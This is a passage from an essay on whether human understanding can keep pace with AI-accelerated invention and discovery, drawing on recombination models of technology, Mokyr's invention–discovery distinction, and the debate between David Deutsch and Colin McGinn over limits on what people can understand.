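Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) derives steady growth in another way. In a version of his model that Clancy works through, the productivity of new combinations follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the best existing technology scores 0, researchers need to examine two combinations on average to find a better one. They need about six if it scores 1 and more than three million if it scores 5. This growing difficulty offsets the growing number of combinations, but only if researchers can sort through the candidates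 for free and spend money just on the promising ones.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought his own mind worked like this. "The sterile combinations", he wrote, "do not even present themselves to the mind". He didn't consciously reject them, so he could not have listed his reasons. A program that predicts good combinations may likewise produce a promising candidate without giving a reason. If a test then confirms that the candidate works, there is one more verified finding but no more understanding than before.

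### Easy to understand, but too many

The recombination view seems to show that people can keep up with technological progress. If every invention combines known parts, someone who knows the parts has little left to learn. An engineer familiar with lasers, computers and photocopiers could probably understand the laser printer in an afternoon. Kary Mullis, who invented the polymerase chain reaction for copying DNA, said that "every step involved had been done already". A superhuman inventor would also have to combine known parts, so people could still follow an explanation of its inventions, like Vinge's Mark Twain and unlike his goldfish.

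The view also seems to imply that people can't keep up, because there are so many combinations. Suppose machines test every pair in Clancy's example, and a person who knows the parts can understand each new idea in one hour. Understanding the ideas from round six would take 765 people a working year of 2,000 hours. Round seven would produce about 12 billion ideas, which would take six million people a year to understand. Round eight would need thousands of times more people than have ever lived.

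These conclusions can both be true, because the first is about whether understanding has a ceiling and the second is about how fast results arrive. If the recombination view is right, there is reason to doubt that a ceiling exists, but people might still fall behind. The backlog would at least be fairly harmless, because people could work out a particular result when they needed it, much as anyone can read any book in a large library even though nobody can read them all.

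### Parts that interact

The hopeful reading assumes that knowing a technology's parts is enough to understand the whole, but Arthur doesn't make that assumption. In his account, people understand a technology when they grasp its principle and see how the components work together to carry it out, and knowing what the components are isn't enough for either.

The omission is serious when the parts affect one another. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman could provide a deeper foundation for their own. In Kauffman's model, each element is either present in a combination or absent, and its contribution depends on whether each of *X* other elements is present. With 20 elements and an *X* of zero, each element makes one contribution when present and another when absent, so 40 numbers describe all the contributions. If *X* is 5, describing them takes 20 ×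 2^6 = 1,280 numbers. If every element affects every other, *X* is 19 and the total is about 21 million. The parts are the same in all three cases, and people might know each of them perfectly well.

Medicine has many such cases. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng points out that drug discovery proceeds by varying and recombining known chemical structures, but chemists cannot predict everything a molecule will do in a human body from its structure.

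Engineers usually avoid the problem by limiting interactions between parts. Arthur describes the main assemblies of a technology as largely self-contained, which is why Starkweather could redesign the mirror without rethinking xerography. The laser printer therefore supports the hopeful reading much better than a cell or a new material does. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to be especially valuable in fields where interactions are dense, such as genomics, drug discovery and materials science. If they are right, AI will add the most findings in fields where knowing the parts is least helpful to people.

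### What counts as a part

It is also unclear what counts as a "known part". Every formal proof recombines axioms and rules of inference, and Arthur includes mathematics in his list of things that evolve by combination. In that sense, the Lean proofs of October 2026 contained nothing new. But a student can learn a formal system's axioms and rules in a few weeks, and so know the parts of every possible proof in that system, yet understand hardly any of the proofs. The same is true of NAND gates and digital circuits, or of the alphabet and novels.

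The same difficulty arises for physical technologies. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an extract from his 2009 book, Arthur considers the objection that penicillin was not a combination of earlier technologies. He replies that turning a mold's effect on bacteria into a medicine required existing processes to isolate the active substance, purify it and produce it. He counts the important processes as the parents of penicillin, and says that which ones are important is "to some degree a matter of taste". He doesn't think this affects his main point, that existing technologies make new ones possible. But it does affect the claim that new technologies will be intelligible, because almost anything is a combination of known parts if the parts are small enough.

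One way to choose the level at which to count parts is to include only what experts already understand, then count the steps from those parts to the new result. An engineer who understands a one-bit adder can see an eight-bit adder as eight of them in a row, each passing a carry to the next. Someone who understands only NAND gates would have to work through 72 of them in a common design. A mathematician can probably follow a proof that joins six familiar theorems. Another proof of the same theorem might be just as much a recombination but take 100,000 elementary steps, with no intermediate result that anyone recognizes.

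At this level, the hopeful reading is that breakthroughs are only a few steps away from things people understand, which could turn out to be false. It has usually been true of human inventions, but perhaps only because a human had to find them. Starkweather, for example, could not have used a combination too intricate for him to think about. A machine that searches and tests by itself has no such limit, so even if every past invention had been intelligible, that would be weak evidence about what machines will produce. The best hope is that people can add the missing levels afterwards by finding useful intermediate results within a long proof and naming them, much as Arthur and Polak's program saved its simpler adders.

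### Competition between major ideas

Li, Lin and Wu (2024) doubt that breakthroughs are combinations. In *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, they argue that breakthroughs happen when a better idea replaces an existing one. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb does the candle's job better. Einstein's account of space and time competed with Newton's in the same way. They argue that combining ideas with very different purposes tends to produce things like a microwave oven with a television in it, which is original but won't replace either the microwave or the television.

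Their evidence comes from 34.8 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2010. They scored each article on a disruption index, which is high if later papers cite the article without also citing its sources, and low if they cite both. Then they paired each disruptive article with the most influential work it cited. In 48% of the pairs, both works belonged to the same research field, 24 times the share expected from random recombination. Articles that drew on more distant fields were also less disruptive on average, in every discipline, period and team size. When Li and colleagues compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers, they found that papers became less disruptive as their authors broadened them.

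To check the index, they asked 20 scientists to name papers that had disrupted their fields, and the nominated papers scored in the top 2% on average. But narrow papers may score higher simply because of how the index is calculated. A paper with a longer list of sources gives later authors more opportunities to cite one of them, and each such citation lowers the paper's score.

The results challenge the expectation that AI will produce breakthroughs by connecting remote fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models how AI could help researchers find such connections, and it associates combinations of closely related ideas with "more incremental innovation". Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but their data are mostly about what a breakthrough competes with and include little about what it consists of. The laser printer competed with the line printer, but Starkweather made it by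 combining a laser with a copier. Einstein's theory competed with Newton's, but he expressed it in a geometry that mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century. A combination of ideas from within one field would also count as narrow on their measure.

Competition between ideas changes what people have to learn. When a new idea replaces an old one in the same field, experts have a considerable advantage over outsiders because they already know the question and the evidence, but part of what they know is now wrong or out of date. Physicists who had spent their careers on Newton's mechanics knew which observations relativity had to explain, but they still had to give up the idea that two events can be simultaneous for everyone.

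## The view that discovery, not invention, decides whether people keep up

Besides combining existing parts, inventors sometimes harness a newly discovered natural phenomenon. According to Arthur, this gives later inventors another part to work with. Engineers who already know the parts have a head start in understanding a new combination of them, but no one has that advantage with a newly discovered phenomenon. This suggests that people's chances of keeping up depend mostly on the pace of discovery, and much less on the pace of invention.

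No one seems to have published this argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction, which takes the difference between combinations and phenomena from Arthur and the difference between inventions and discoveries from Mokyr:

1. Anyone who knows the parts of a new combination can learn how it works fairly cheaply.
2. Nobody can work out a new phenomenon from what they already know, so everyone has to learn it afresh.
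3. Most of the work of keeping up with technology therefore comes from discoveries.
4. Inventions can multiply without leaving people behind, as long as discoveries don't arrive faster than people can learn them.

Arthur uses "phenomenon" to mean an effect that exists whether or not anyone has a use for it. For example, air pressure fell with altitude before anyone thought of using this to measure altitude. In a passage from his 2009 book that HackerNoon reproduces, he compares phenomena to seams in a mine. People stumbled on the shallow ones, such as the heat from rubbing wood together. Chemical effects lay deeper, and the deepest, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, were out of reach before modern science.

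One group of related discoveries can lead to new inventions for a long time. Between 1800 and 1875, physicists came to understand a group of electrical phenomena that included induction and electromagnetic radiation. Arthur traces the telegraph, the electric motor, the telephone, the vacuum tube, and eventually radio, television, radar and computers to these phenomena. Someone who had learned them already had much of what they needed to follow a century of inventions.

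### GPS and X-rays

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), Arthur uses the Global Positioning System as an example of a technology made from existing parts: satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. If the signal took 0.07 seconds, the satellite is about 21,000 kilometers away, and the receiver is somewhere on a sphere of that radius around it. The spheres around three satellites meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. The receiver needs a fourth satellite because its cheap clock is inaccurate, and an error of a millionth of a second would throw each distance off by 300 meters. With four signals, it can solve four equations for its three coordinates and its clock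 error.

An engineer who knew about radio and clocks could learn all this from a one-page explanation. The one surprise might be that the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, enough to make a measured distance wrong by 11 kilometers after one day. But the theory of relativity predicts this gain, and Einstein had finished the theory more than sixty years before the first GPS satellite was launched.

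Nobody could have predicted X-rays from the physics of early 1895. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by accident that year, and within two months he had circulated an article with a picture of the bones in his wife's hand, which made the medical use obvious. Physicists disagreed about what the rays were until 1912, when experiments with crystals showed that they were waves like light but much shorter. Doctors also had to learn from experience that the rays burned skin and could cause cancer. They could have understood everything about an X-ray machine's glass tubes and high-voltage coils without suspecting either danger.

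### What people have to learn

These examples fit the argument, but they also show a weakness in it, which is that whether people can derive a result is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn. No one could have derived the most useful fact about X-rays, that they pass through flesh more easily than through bone, but anyone can learn it in a minute. Mathematical proofs are often the reverse, since they follow from familiar axioms but may take months to understand.

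Even if discoveries take much longer to learn than inventions, enough inventions will still overwhelm anyone who tries to learn them all. Suppose a discovery takes 1,000 hours to learn and an invention takes one. A field with ten discoveries and 1,000 inventions a year then produces 11,000 hours of learning, 10,000 of them from discoveries. If inventions double every two years while discoveries stay at ten, the total reaches 42,000 hours in year ten, and more than three-quarters of it comes from inventions. If discoveries doubled instead and inventions stayed at 1,000, the total would be 321,000 hours.

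People who know the parts could still figure out how a particular invention works, as they can with GPS. But inventions would then still leave people behind, even though people could catch up when they needed to.

Learning the parts can also take a long time. Arthur says that information is nearly free, but that taking it in and using it is not. Kary Mullis's method for copying DNA used only known steps, but Arthur points out that combining them was easy only for someone with long experience of working with DNA. He describes such experience as a craft that grows over decades in particular laboratories and includes knowing what is unlikely to work and whom to ask. Each new generation has to start again, and must also learn the old discoveries that still matter. Even in a decade that added no electrical discoveries, an engineering student would have two centuries of them to learn. The amount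 people have to learn therefore depends on how many discoveries have accumulated, as well as on how fast new ones arrive.

### Techniques that nobody could explain

In 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave a surgical patient ether through a simple inhaler, a glass globe with a mouthpiece. Ether was a familiar chemical, but no one could explain why its vapor kept a person from feeling surgery. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more easily an anesthetic dissolves in oil, the smaller the dose that works. This suggested that anesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later researchers focused on proteins in those membranes, and the explanation is still incomplete.

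Ether anesthesia thus combined known parts but relied on an unexplained phenomenon. Someone who knew the parts could understand the inhaler but not what the ether did to the brain.

Mokyr calls a technique a "singleton" if people know only that it works. One of the most successful was vaccination against smallpox, which Edward Jenner introduced in 1796. It led to no other vaccines until the germ theory of disease, and smallpox kept flaring up until the end of the nineteenth century because people used vaccination wrongly. The cure for scurvy had a similar history. The Dutch East India Company was growing citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope by the mid-seventeenth century, but people repeatedly forgot and rediscovered that fresh fruit prevents the disease.

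Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarizes Mokyr's conclusion that innovations can keep generating further innovations only if scientists can explain why they work. If this is right, inventions that nobody understands can't advance very far beyond science. There are exceptions, though. Mokyr says that drug research still partly involves trying every bottle on the shelf, and Arthur exempts combinatorial chemistry and synthetic biology from his own theory because researchers in those fields combine things at random and test the results. If testing became cheap enough, unexplained techniques could accumulate in many more fields.

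These cases also show that discovery can reduce the amount people have to learn. Mokyr divides knowledge about nature into observations of phenomena and the regularities and laws that make sense of them. A new observation gives people one more thing to learn, but a new law may leave them with less to learn. Before the germ theory, people had to take vaccination, hand-washing and the preservation of food in sealed jars on trust as separate facts. Afterwards, a student who learned one theory could see why they all worked. Surgeons who used ether in 1846 could not explain it because no one had yet made the necessary discovery, not because discoveries were coming too fast.

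### Instruments and the link between the two rates

The argument treats invention and discovery as separate, but some inventions are instruments that make discoveries possible. In his short history of technology, Arthur describes how scientists used the thermometer, the calorimeter and the torsion balance to study heat, chemistry and electricity. This work led to new technologies, which then revealed still finer phenomena such as X-rays. *Rethinking what leads the way*, a New York Times article about his book, adds the microscope, the telescope and automated DNA sequencing, without which science would be much weaker.

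Ordinary machines can also lead to discoveries. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) gives the example of the suction pump. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhorred a vacuum, which implied that a pump could raise water to any height. To everyone's surprise, pumps failed above about ten meters, because the weight of the atmosphere pushes the water up and can lift it only that far. Everyone who used a pump understood the pipe, the piston and the valves, but people still learned something new about the world from combining them.

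An instrument can also mislead people who don't understand it. Early telescopes made stars look like small discs. Some astronomers thought the discs showed the stars' true size and argued that the Earth doesn't go around the Sun, because if it did, the stars would have to be implausibly large.

Mokyr thinks that discovery and invention eventually began to speed each other up, and that this kept the Industrial Revolution going, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out. Koschnick tested the idea on nearly 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, together with short descriptions of eighteenth-century patents. English publishers filled title pages with summaries averaging 55 words, so he could use a language model to compare the works' contents. He scored a work as innovative if it resembled the next twenty years of work in its field more than earlier work. Then he measured how much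 technical works drew on recent science and scientific works on recent technology.

Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative than others from the same field and year, but by 1760–1779 a doubling of science's influence went with 10.6% more innovation. Technology's influence on scientific works made no difference before 1740, but by 1760–1779 a doubling went with 8.3% more innovation. Influence from unrelated subjects such as poetry and drama showed no such pattern. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) dates the improvement in feedback between science and technology to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when scientists began to insist on precise measurement and controlled experiments. If Koschnick is right, the benefits did not show until the middle of the eighteenth century.

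Koschnick's results are correlations, and he doesn't claim that borrowing from another field caused a particular work to be innovative. His score shows whether later works resembled a book, but not whether the book was correct. It is also noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, its raw correlation with later citations is only 0.02. He also leaves out medicine, where many of the famous unexplained techniques are found. Still, the timing fits a prediction Mokyr made long before anyone could test it this way.

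If invention speeds up discovery, people can't count on discoveries staying rare while inventions multiply. Suppose that one invention in a hundred is an instrument, and that each instrument reveals one new phenomenon. Discoveries are then a hundred times rarer than inventions, but their number doubles just as often. If both double every two years, then in about 13 years there will be as many discoveries a year as there are inventions now. The link might weaken if deeper phenomena take ever more effort to find, which is one reason some people expect progress to slow. Arthur's theory doesn't predict which will happen. In his review *An -ology of technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), Dan Gordon complained that the theory gives little help in predicting whether technology will keep accelerating or what might hold it back.

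### Lawmakers and the public

Lawmakers, judges and ordinary users have to adapt to inventions regardless of how well experts understand them. GPS required no new physics, but it allowed the police to fix a tracker to a car and cheaply record its movements for weeks. The system became fully operational in 1995, but the US Supreme Court did not rule until 2012, in *United States v. Jones*, that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car to monitor its movements was a search under the Constitution. Because the majority relied on the police having physically interfered with the car, the ruling left unclear how the law applied to phones that report their own location.

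The American sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of delay "cultural lag" in 1922. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker generally had to prove the employer's negligence in court, and most states began to pass compensation laws only after 1910. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that makes such delays hard to avoid. While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

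*Why the invention rate exceeds the innovation rate*, a chapter on a University of Texas website, attributes the delay partly to a shortage of discoveries about people. Engineers can often test a design in a simulation because natural scientists have learned enough to make numerical predictions. Social scientists usually can't do this for a new policy or a new way to run a company, so someone has to try it for real. Governments rarely try different policies side by side, partly because they have to treat citizens equally. Farming is an exception, since public research stations test new methods and local agents teach farmers the ones that work.

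If this explanation is right, faster discovery would help society keep up, provided it happened in the social sciences. But a lack of knowledge is only part of the problem, because legislators may understand an invention's effects and still disagree about what to do.

Law can also help or hinder people who want to learn about inventions. The law scholar Thibault Schrepel describes technology and institutions as shaping each other, and the history of patents is a good example. Koschnick notes that England did not routinely require inventors to describe their inventions in writing until 1734. Even then, people had to know the patent holder's name to read the description. An engineer who knew all the parts of a new machine might still have had no practical way to find out how they fitted together.

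### If machines make the discoveries

*Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, an essay on the GreaterWrong website, argues that neural networks can be very good at recombining ideas but can't add really new ones. If that were true, AI would mainly speed up invention, and people could still work out particular inventions as they needed them. But a discovery doesn't have to begin with a new idea. Röntgen found X-rays by accident, and in 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mold had stopped bacteria from growing. A machine that ran enough experiments would also get unexpected results, and to make a discovery it would only have to recognize that one of them was odd.

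People have often had time to get used to a discovery before it affected their lives. Fleming's observation took 13 years to become a usable drug. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 5* suggests that AI will change only the dates on the curve of future knowledge. But the dates matter a great deal to people who have to learn that knowledge. If fifty years of discoveries arrived in five, each year would bring ten times as much to learn. Over fifty years, most of a field's members retire and their successors learn the new phenomena as students, but over five years the existing members would have to learn nearly everything mid-career. Discovery is most likely to speed up this much in fields like mathematics, where machines don't have to wait for experiments.

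Whether people keep up also depends heavily on whether machines find explanations as well as phenomena. If a machine discovered a hundred effective drugs a year but not why they worked, doctors would be in the same position with each drug as Morton's surgeons were with ether. If it also found one mechanism that accounted for all hundred, doctors would have a single theory to learn, provided they could understand it.

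## The view that human understanding has no ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that people could understand any theory that a machine could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". For him, a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to change without ruining it. The claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold is easy to test but explains nothing, because it would be just as plausible with two kilograms. According to *Book Review*, a summary on the GreaterWrong website, perhaps the book's most central claim is that nothing is beyond human understanding in the way that trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee's.

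If Deutsch is right, people who fell behind could always catch up with enough time and help, like Mark Twain in Vinge's example, and would never be in the position of the goldfish.

### From computers to explanations

Deutsch's argument starts from what he calls jumps to universality, in which a small change gives a system unlimited range. The ancient Greek way of writing numbers could only express numbers up to a certain size, but today's ten digits can express any number because a digit's value depends on its position.

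Computers made a similar jump. Mechanical calculators could do only the operations their builders had designed them for. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other if the other machine's rules were written on its tape. A universal computer therefore needs only a new program to do a new kind of computation.

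A person with a pencil and enough paper can also imitate any computer, though very slowly. At one step a second, they would need about 32 years to repeat one second's work by a processor that does a billion steps a second, and about 114,000 years to repeat an hour's work.

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), applies universality to thought roughly as follows:

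1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. People can therefore think anything an artificial mind can think, unless they lack the speed or the memory.
5. Technology can make up for both, because people can use whatever makes the machines faster.

In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 episode of the Waking Up podcast, the writer Sam Harris asked Deutsch why a superintelligent alien would have any more success explaining its knowledge to us than we would have explaining ours to a chicken. Deutsch answered that if the alien's knowledge took up a terabyte and our brains could hold only 100 gigabytes, we could in principle enlarge our brains.

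The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some concepts may need a kind of brain we don't have, and that extra memory and speed would not help. Deutsch replied in *David Deutsch*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that any specialized part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job. By this argument, such a device would let someone born without the part needed to feel love feel it.

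### The program that nobody understands

The argument from hardware applies to other brains and machines too. Deutsch said in a later interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, that brains, chess engines and language models are all the same in this respect and differ only in their programs. He also guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold a human-like mind if surgeons could rewire it neuron by neuron. But chimpanzees don't understand trigonometry, so having a universal computer for a brain is clearly not enough. The view therefore depends on the claim that humans already run a program that can produce any explanation.

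Deutsch thinks this program works by guessing and then criticizing the guesses, and that our ancestors had it hundreds of thousands of years ago. His evidence is that they made fires and clothes. He argues that nobody can copy such complicated behavior without guessing what each action is for. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but it doesn't show that they can learn everything. Deutsch told Sana that nobody understands the program yet, even in principle, so nobody can inspect it to see whether its range is unlimited.

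Number systems are also a doubtful comparison. Ten digits can express every whole number because there is a rule for writing the next one that always works. No such rule guarantees that guessing will reach every idea. A program that lists the even numbers will run forever without reaching seven, and a mind might likewise produce new ideas forever without producing the one it needs.

The Deep Dish's *Book review* gives another of Deutsch's reasons, that claiming a limit on what people can explain amounts to appealing to the supernatural. This draws on what he calls a "momentous dichotomy", that either the laws of nature forbid a physical change or people could bring it about with the right knowledge. If no amount of knowledge were enough, that would be a regularity in nature, and a law would explain it. But the dichotomy is about what people could do with the right knowledge, and they might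 be unable to acquire that knowledge. The chimpanzee's trouble with trigonometry presumably has an ordinary biological explanation, and a human limit could have one too.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, because it is a philosophical theory. He thinks anyone who asserts a limit should explain why it exists, as mathematicians did when they proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer them. He said that even if the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down and study its properties. Asking for an explanation of a supposed limit is fair, but Deutsch should also explain why the human program has no limits.

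### Memory, speed and following rules

No real brain or computer has the endless tape of Turing's machine. For this reason, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jaron Lanier* that such machines are "not universal in practice".

Some truths are too big for any finite mind. In any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If a formula gave the greatest length a proof could need, a computer could settle any statement by checking every proof up to that length. Turing's work implies that no computer can do this, so no such formula exists. Some of these proofs must be too long to fit in the observable universe. But machines can't handle proofs that long either, so such proofs are no reason to think that machines will outrun human understanding. Only truths that a machine can handle and a person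 can't are relevant to that question.

Deutsch would give the person more memory, but understanding seems to depend less on how much people can store than on how much they can think about at once. Psychologists estimate that most people can keep only about four separate items in mind at a time, and a notebook doesn't raise that limit. People get around it by grouping items, as the engineer did with the one-bit adders, but a machine's proof may not divide into meaningful groups.

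A harder problem is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. Someone could likewise work through an AI's program by hand and arrive at a correct proof without knowing why the theorem is true.

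Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if it does, the man still can't explain or defend his answers, as someone who understands a finding must be able to. Deutsch wouldn't count rule-following as understanding either, since he calls the mental addition of 357 and 753 "mindless". His argument therefore requires the extra hardware and software to become part of the person's own thinking. This may well be possible, but a goldfish with enough additions could understand calculus too. Whether *human* understanding has a ceiling then depends partly on how much engineers can add to a mind before it stops being human.

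### Language, abstraction and groups

Robin Hanson made a less ambitious argument against a ceiling in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Our best theories of language, logic and computation, he wrote, distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but can do little to abstract from their experience or pass it on. Because humans acquired a general language, Hanson saw little reason to doubt that a greater mind's concepts could be explained to us. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

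This is a good reason to doubt that we are to machines as goldfish are to us. It is less convincing as an argument that we could understand everything, because people can state many things they don't understand. English can express any theorem, including ones no English speaker can follow. Hanson also wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. If that counts as understanding, it is much less than mathematicians want from a proof.

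Hanson added that groups already understand things that no member does, so limits on individuals need not stop progress. In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that probably no single scientist understands all the details of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

Groups help most when people can understand the pieces separately and somebody knows how they fit together. Suppose 100 mathematicians divide up a 100,000-step proof and each checks 1,000 steps. They will have verified the whole proof, but quite possibly none of them could say why the theorem holds, and they would not learn why by combining their reports.

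### Why people differ in what they learn

If everyone has the same universal ability, it is puzzling that some people learn so much more than others. Patel told Deutsch that 21% to 24% of Americans had scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and that people at this level can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, and that a problem affecting so many people could not be one of hardware. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When his own relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He argued that people who can't read a driver's license may have grown up in effectively a different culture, and would have to learn much more than one skill.

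Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch answered that adoptive parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share that researchers had not thought to measure. Patel found it odd that parents could reliably detect a trait that researchers had missed.

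Patel has the stronger argument here, since Deutsch offered no evidence that such a trait exists. The twin studies suggest that genes affect how well people do on certain tests, but they don't establish a ceiling on understanding, because someone who learns slowly may still come to understand the same things. Deutsch also allows that people may inherit some of their mental software and still be able to change it.

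The differences do affect how long understanding takes. A person who would need 200 years to learn quantum computing has no ceiling in Deutsch's sense, but will die without learning it. The best mathematicians could be in the same position with some theories that machines produce.

### Minds that are closed to some truths

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some truths are closed to us. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand the theory. Armadillos, for example, are closed to arithmetic, although arithmetic is not mysterious. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it might wonder why water boils but could never find out.

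McGinn's example of something humans can't understand is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but thinks we can't form a concept of that property. People can observe their own experiences by looking inward, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Examining a brain doesn't help either, because they find an object in space, and McGinn argues that no spatial property could explain experience. Scientists can infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but in his view they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and explaining physical observations never requires anything except more physical properties.

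McGinn thinks greater intelligence would not help. Descendants with larger frontal lobes would "still be stumped" if they formed their concepts in the same way. In Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, he says that language is objectively more complicated than pain but easier for us to understand. The limit he describes therefore comes from a poor fit between a mind and a subject, whereas Deutsch allows only for limits of speed and memory. Deutsch also disagrees with him about consciousness. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes Deutsch as saying "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery".

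The weakest step in McGinn's argument concerns inference. He concedes that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without either might solve the problem of consciousness. But physicists already combine mathematics with observation. They describe quantum states with complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and which nobody discovered by looking at small objects. McGinn would have to show that no such combination could ever explain consciousness.

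Boudry and colleagues object that to be so confident, McGinn would need to understand consciousness, the human mind and the mismatch between them, which is more than his own theory allows him to know. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that anyone who poses a supposedly unanswerable question has already started the research that might answer it. Dennett's point doesn't refute McGinn, because McGinn's imaginary mind can ask why water boils, but it does show why examples are so hard to give. To prove that a theory is beyond us, someone would have to know much of its content, and if there are truths we can't even ask about, we will have no examples of them.

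Boudry and colleagues also separate having an accurate theory from grasping it intuitively. For example, a tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Each corner has four coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this, but probably nobody can picture the result. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, yet physicists can explain the theory, defend it and argue about it, so it counts as an understood finding by the definition used here. Experts even develop some intuition for it, and can often tell that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation.

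### What would be evidence of a ceiling

Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each further step taking more effort. This suggests a way to look for a limit. Suppose a machine produces a theory that makes excellent predictions, and people try to understand it with better notation, more colleagues and more time. If each kind of help gets them a little further, they are in a swamp. It would be fairly strong evidence of a wall if generations of researchers all stopped at the same place whatever help they had, while quite different minds had no trouble with the theory. The evidence would be stronger still if the theory were short, since length alone could keep people from understanding a long one.

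A tested account of how humans form concepts could also be evidence of a ceiling, if it predicted which theories we could not understand. McGinn attempts such a prediction, but his argument relies on an account of concepts that psychologists have not established.

The best evidence against a ceiling is that people have understood things for which evolution did not prepare them. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, adapted to slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though our brains have hardly changed since. But the theories people have understood, like human inventions, are a biased sample, because they all came from human minds. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are a better test. If mathematicians can explain nearly all of them, including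 those that look least like human work, a ceiling in mathematics will seem less likely.

### In principle and in time

Even if people could eventually understand everything, they might not do so soon enough. A theory that takes fifty years to understand can't help with a decision that people must make in five. Harris raised this problem with Deutsch by imagining machines that think a million times faster than we do, and so do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that the machines would be one year ahead before they were 20,000 years ahead, and that by then people would have brain add-ons to help them keep up.

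Harris asked what would happen if such a machine were easier to build than the add-ons. Deutsch thought this "a bit implausible", but in mathematics machines seem to be arriving first. When OpenAI released its proofs in October 2026, brain implants let some paralyzed people control a computer but didn't help anyone think faster. Deutsch also told Sana that people can benefit from faster computers just as artificial minds can. But a mathematician with a faster computer still reads at the same speed. Deutsch estimated that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, and in the earlier model of a growing backlog, doubling people's capacity once gains them only two years.

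Deutsch doesn't claim that people will keep up. He told Patel that our unlimited horizons do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere". When Harris asked him to imagine a world where nobody could begin to follow Turing's work, he answered that this had been the situation for nearly all of human existence. He said people had the ability, but their cultures suppressed new ideas. On his account, human understanding had no ceiling even during the hundreds of thousands of years when people used fire without knowing why it burns.

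## The view that progress will slow before it outruns us

Deutsch is optimistic about what people can understand, but he does not say how fast discovery will proceed. Other writers expect people to keep up because research gets harder as it goes on. If the flow of new results levels off, a community that learns at a steady rate might be able to absorb them.

### More researchers for the same growth

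The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as a rate of improvement, such as the yearly growth in crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

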